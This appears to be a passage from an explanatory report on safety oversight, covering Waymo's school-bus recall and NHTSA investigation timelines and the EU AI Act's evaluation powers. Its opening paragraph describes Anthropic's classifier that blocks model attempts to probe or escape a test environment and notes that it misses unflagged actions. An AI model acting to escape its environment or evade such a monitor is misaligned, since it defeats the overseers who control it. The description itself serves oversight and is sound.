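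Anthropic also has a narrower restriction. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that checks a model's actions as they happen for aggressive attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm interrupts only one test, so it makes sense to block first and let a person look afterwards. The classifier doesn't protect against actions it fails to flag.

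### Waymo and the school buses

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigates suspected defects in stages. It starts with a preliminary evaluation, may move to a more detailed engineering analysis, and can end with a recall. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives targets of eight months for the first stage and 18 months for the second. If nobody acted until both were complete, a dangerous defect could stay on the road for 26 months even if the agency met its targets.

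NHTSA does not always meet its time targets for investigations. It took 17 months to close its preliminary evaluation of Tesla's driver-assistance system and upgrade it to an engineering analysis, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). A company can also recall vehicles before an engineering analysis begins. Avride, which develops self-driving cars, did so about three and a half months after its preliminary evaluation began, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*.

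Waymo, a driverless taxi service, also issued a recall without waiting for an engineering analysis. On 22 September 2025, one of its cars in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the preliminary evaluation that the agency opened on 17 October based on a single media report. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

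Waymo's engineers identified a cause the same month. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), an August software release had changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars stopped for a school bus, then drove on because the software wrongly classified them as being in its way. On 30 October Waymo decided to send a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and all the affected cars received it between 5 and 17 November. The company filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of no collisions linked to the fault, but it knew of 12 traffic citations, the last on 14 November, two weeks after it decided to send the fix.

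Austin's school district had meanwhile recorded 19 incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in one of them a car stopped briefly, then went on while a student was crossing the street. The district asked Waymo to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times. On 24 November, Topka wrote to Waymo for NHTSA's defects office to ask whether it had done so or planned to (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). The news report *Waymo school buses probe* says the district told Reuters that Waymo had refused. It adds that at least five of the incidents came after Waymo said it had issued an update.

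The district's request was a well-designed provisional restriction. It would have taken the cars off the road for a few hours on school days, when this fault could do the most harm, and left the rest of the service running. A fault was also likely, because Waymo had found one itself and the later incidents gave reason to doubt that the fix was complete.

Waymo had a reasonable argument against the restriction. Its chief safety officer told The Robot Report that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. If that is right, and if human drivers replace the restricted taxis, a restriction could cause some injuries as well as prevent them. But the figure is an average over all driving and doesn't show that the cars were safer near stopped school buses. For a restriction of a few hours a day, the case for agreeing to the district's request seems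 stronger.

A later incident shows why a fix also needs a second check. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote human assistant to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No" and the car drove past, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the separate federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The software fault that Waymo had fixed does not explain this incident, so an auditor who tested only the repaired software could have approved it while cars kept passing buses for another reason.

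On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation of whether a recall has worked. Most of the school-bus incidents it had identified came after the date on which Waymo reported that the fix was complete. This is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show that the fix made no difference. The faulty software had been in wide use for only about nine weeks before that date, while the period afterwards may have lasted up to a year. If there were 10 incidents in the nine weeks and 15 in the following 50, most would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate had fallen by almost three-quarters. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the agency has not published the total and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

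The query came more than a year after the preliminary evaluation opened. Waymo was right to change its software without waiting for the agency. Its mistake was probably to treat the change as a substitute for a temporary restriction before anyone had good evidence that the change worked.

### Who can compel a second look in the EU?

OpenAI and Anthropic both acted without an order from a regulator. In the European Union, four articles of the AI Act bear on what happens if a company does not act by itself:

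| Article | Who must or may act | In force in December 2026? | Must the evaluator be independent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 72 | The provider of a high-risk system must monitor how it performs in use | Formally, but with little practical effect yet | No |
| 73 | The provider must report serious incidents and investigate them | Formally, but with little practical effect yet | No |
| 79 | A national authority must evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think it presents a risk | Yes | The authority is separate from the provider, but need not use outside experts |
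| 92 | The Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model | Yes | Only if the Commission appoints outside experts |

The dates changed in July 2026, when the EU amended the Act. Under the amended *Article 113*, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, including all four of these articles. But Articles 72 and 73 concern high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems apply later. They apply from 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring. For AI built into regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). A chatbot that gives refund advice will probably not count as high-risk even then.

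Article 73 requires a provider to investigate after a serious incident, but the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. To preserve evidence in the same way, a company that rolls back a faulty version should keep an exact copy of it.

Article 79 is the nearest thing to a compulsory second look. If a national authority has "sufficient reason" to consider that a system presents a risk, it must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 79*, if the system does not comply, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, and provisionally restricts or prohibits it if the company does too little. Because these provisional measures come after the evaluation, the procedure is closer to waiting than to restricting a system on a first alarm.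 Many of the requirements the authority would check are also rules for high-risk systems that do not apply yet.

For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, the power lies with the European Commission. *Article 92* lets its AI Office evaluate a model if the information it has gathered is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The office can demand access to the model and its source code, and the company faces a fine if it refuses. But the article doesn't require an evaluation, so nobody can count on one.

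Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, evaluators' access can include the model's weights and everything the company's own employees can use. The Commission can also make the company turn off logging that would track the evaluators' work, which makes it harder for the company to learn what they are testing.

In urgent cases with a risk of serious damage, the same regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one on first examination. That standard is sensible for an interim step, but it covers only breaches of the law. A model that flatters its users might do harm without breaking any rule in the Act.

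None of the four articles requires the second evaluator to be independent in every case. The Commission may appoint outside experts under Article 92, but they must be independent of AI companies. When judging their independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months.

These criteria concern conflicts of interest, so an expert with no ties to the company could still reuse its test prompts or its AI judge. The Commission would have to prohibit that when it plans the evaluation.
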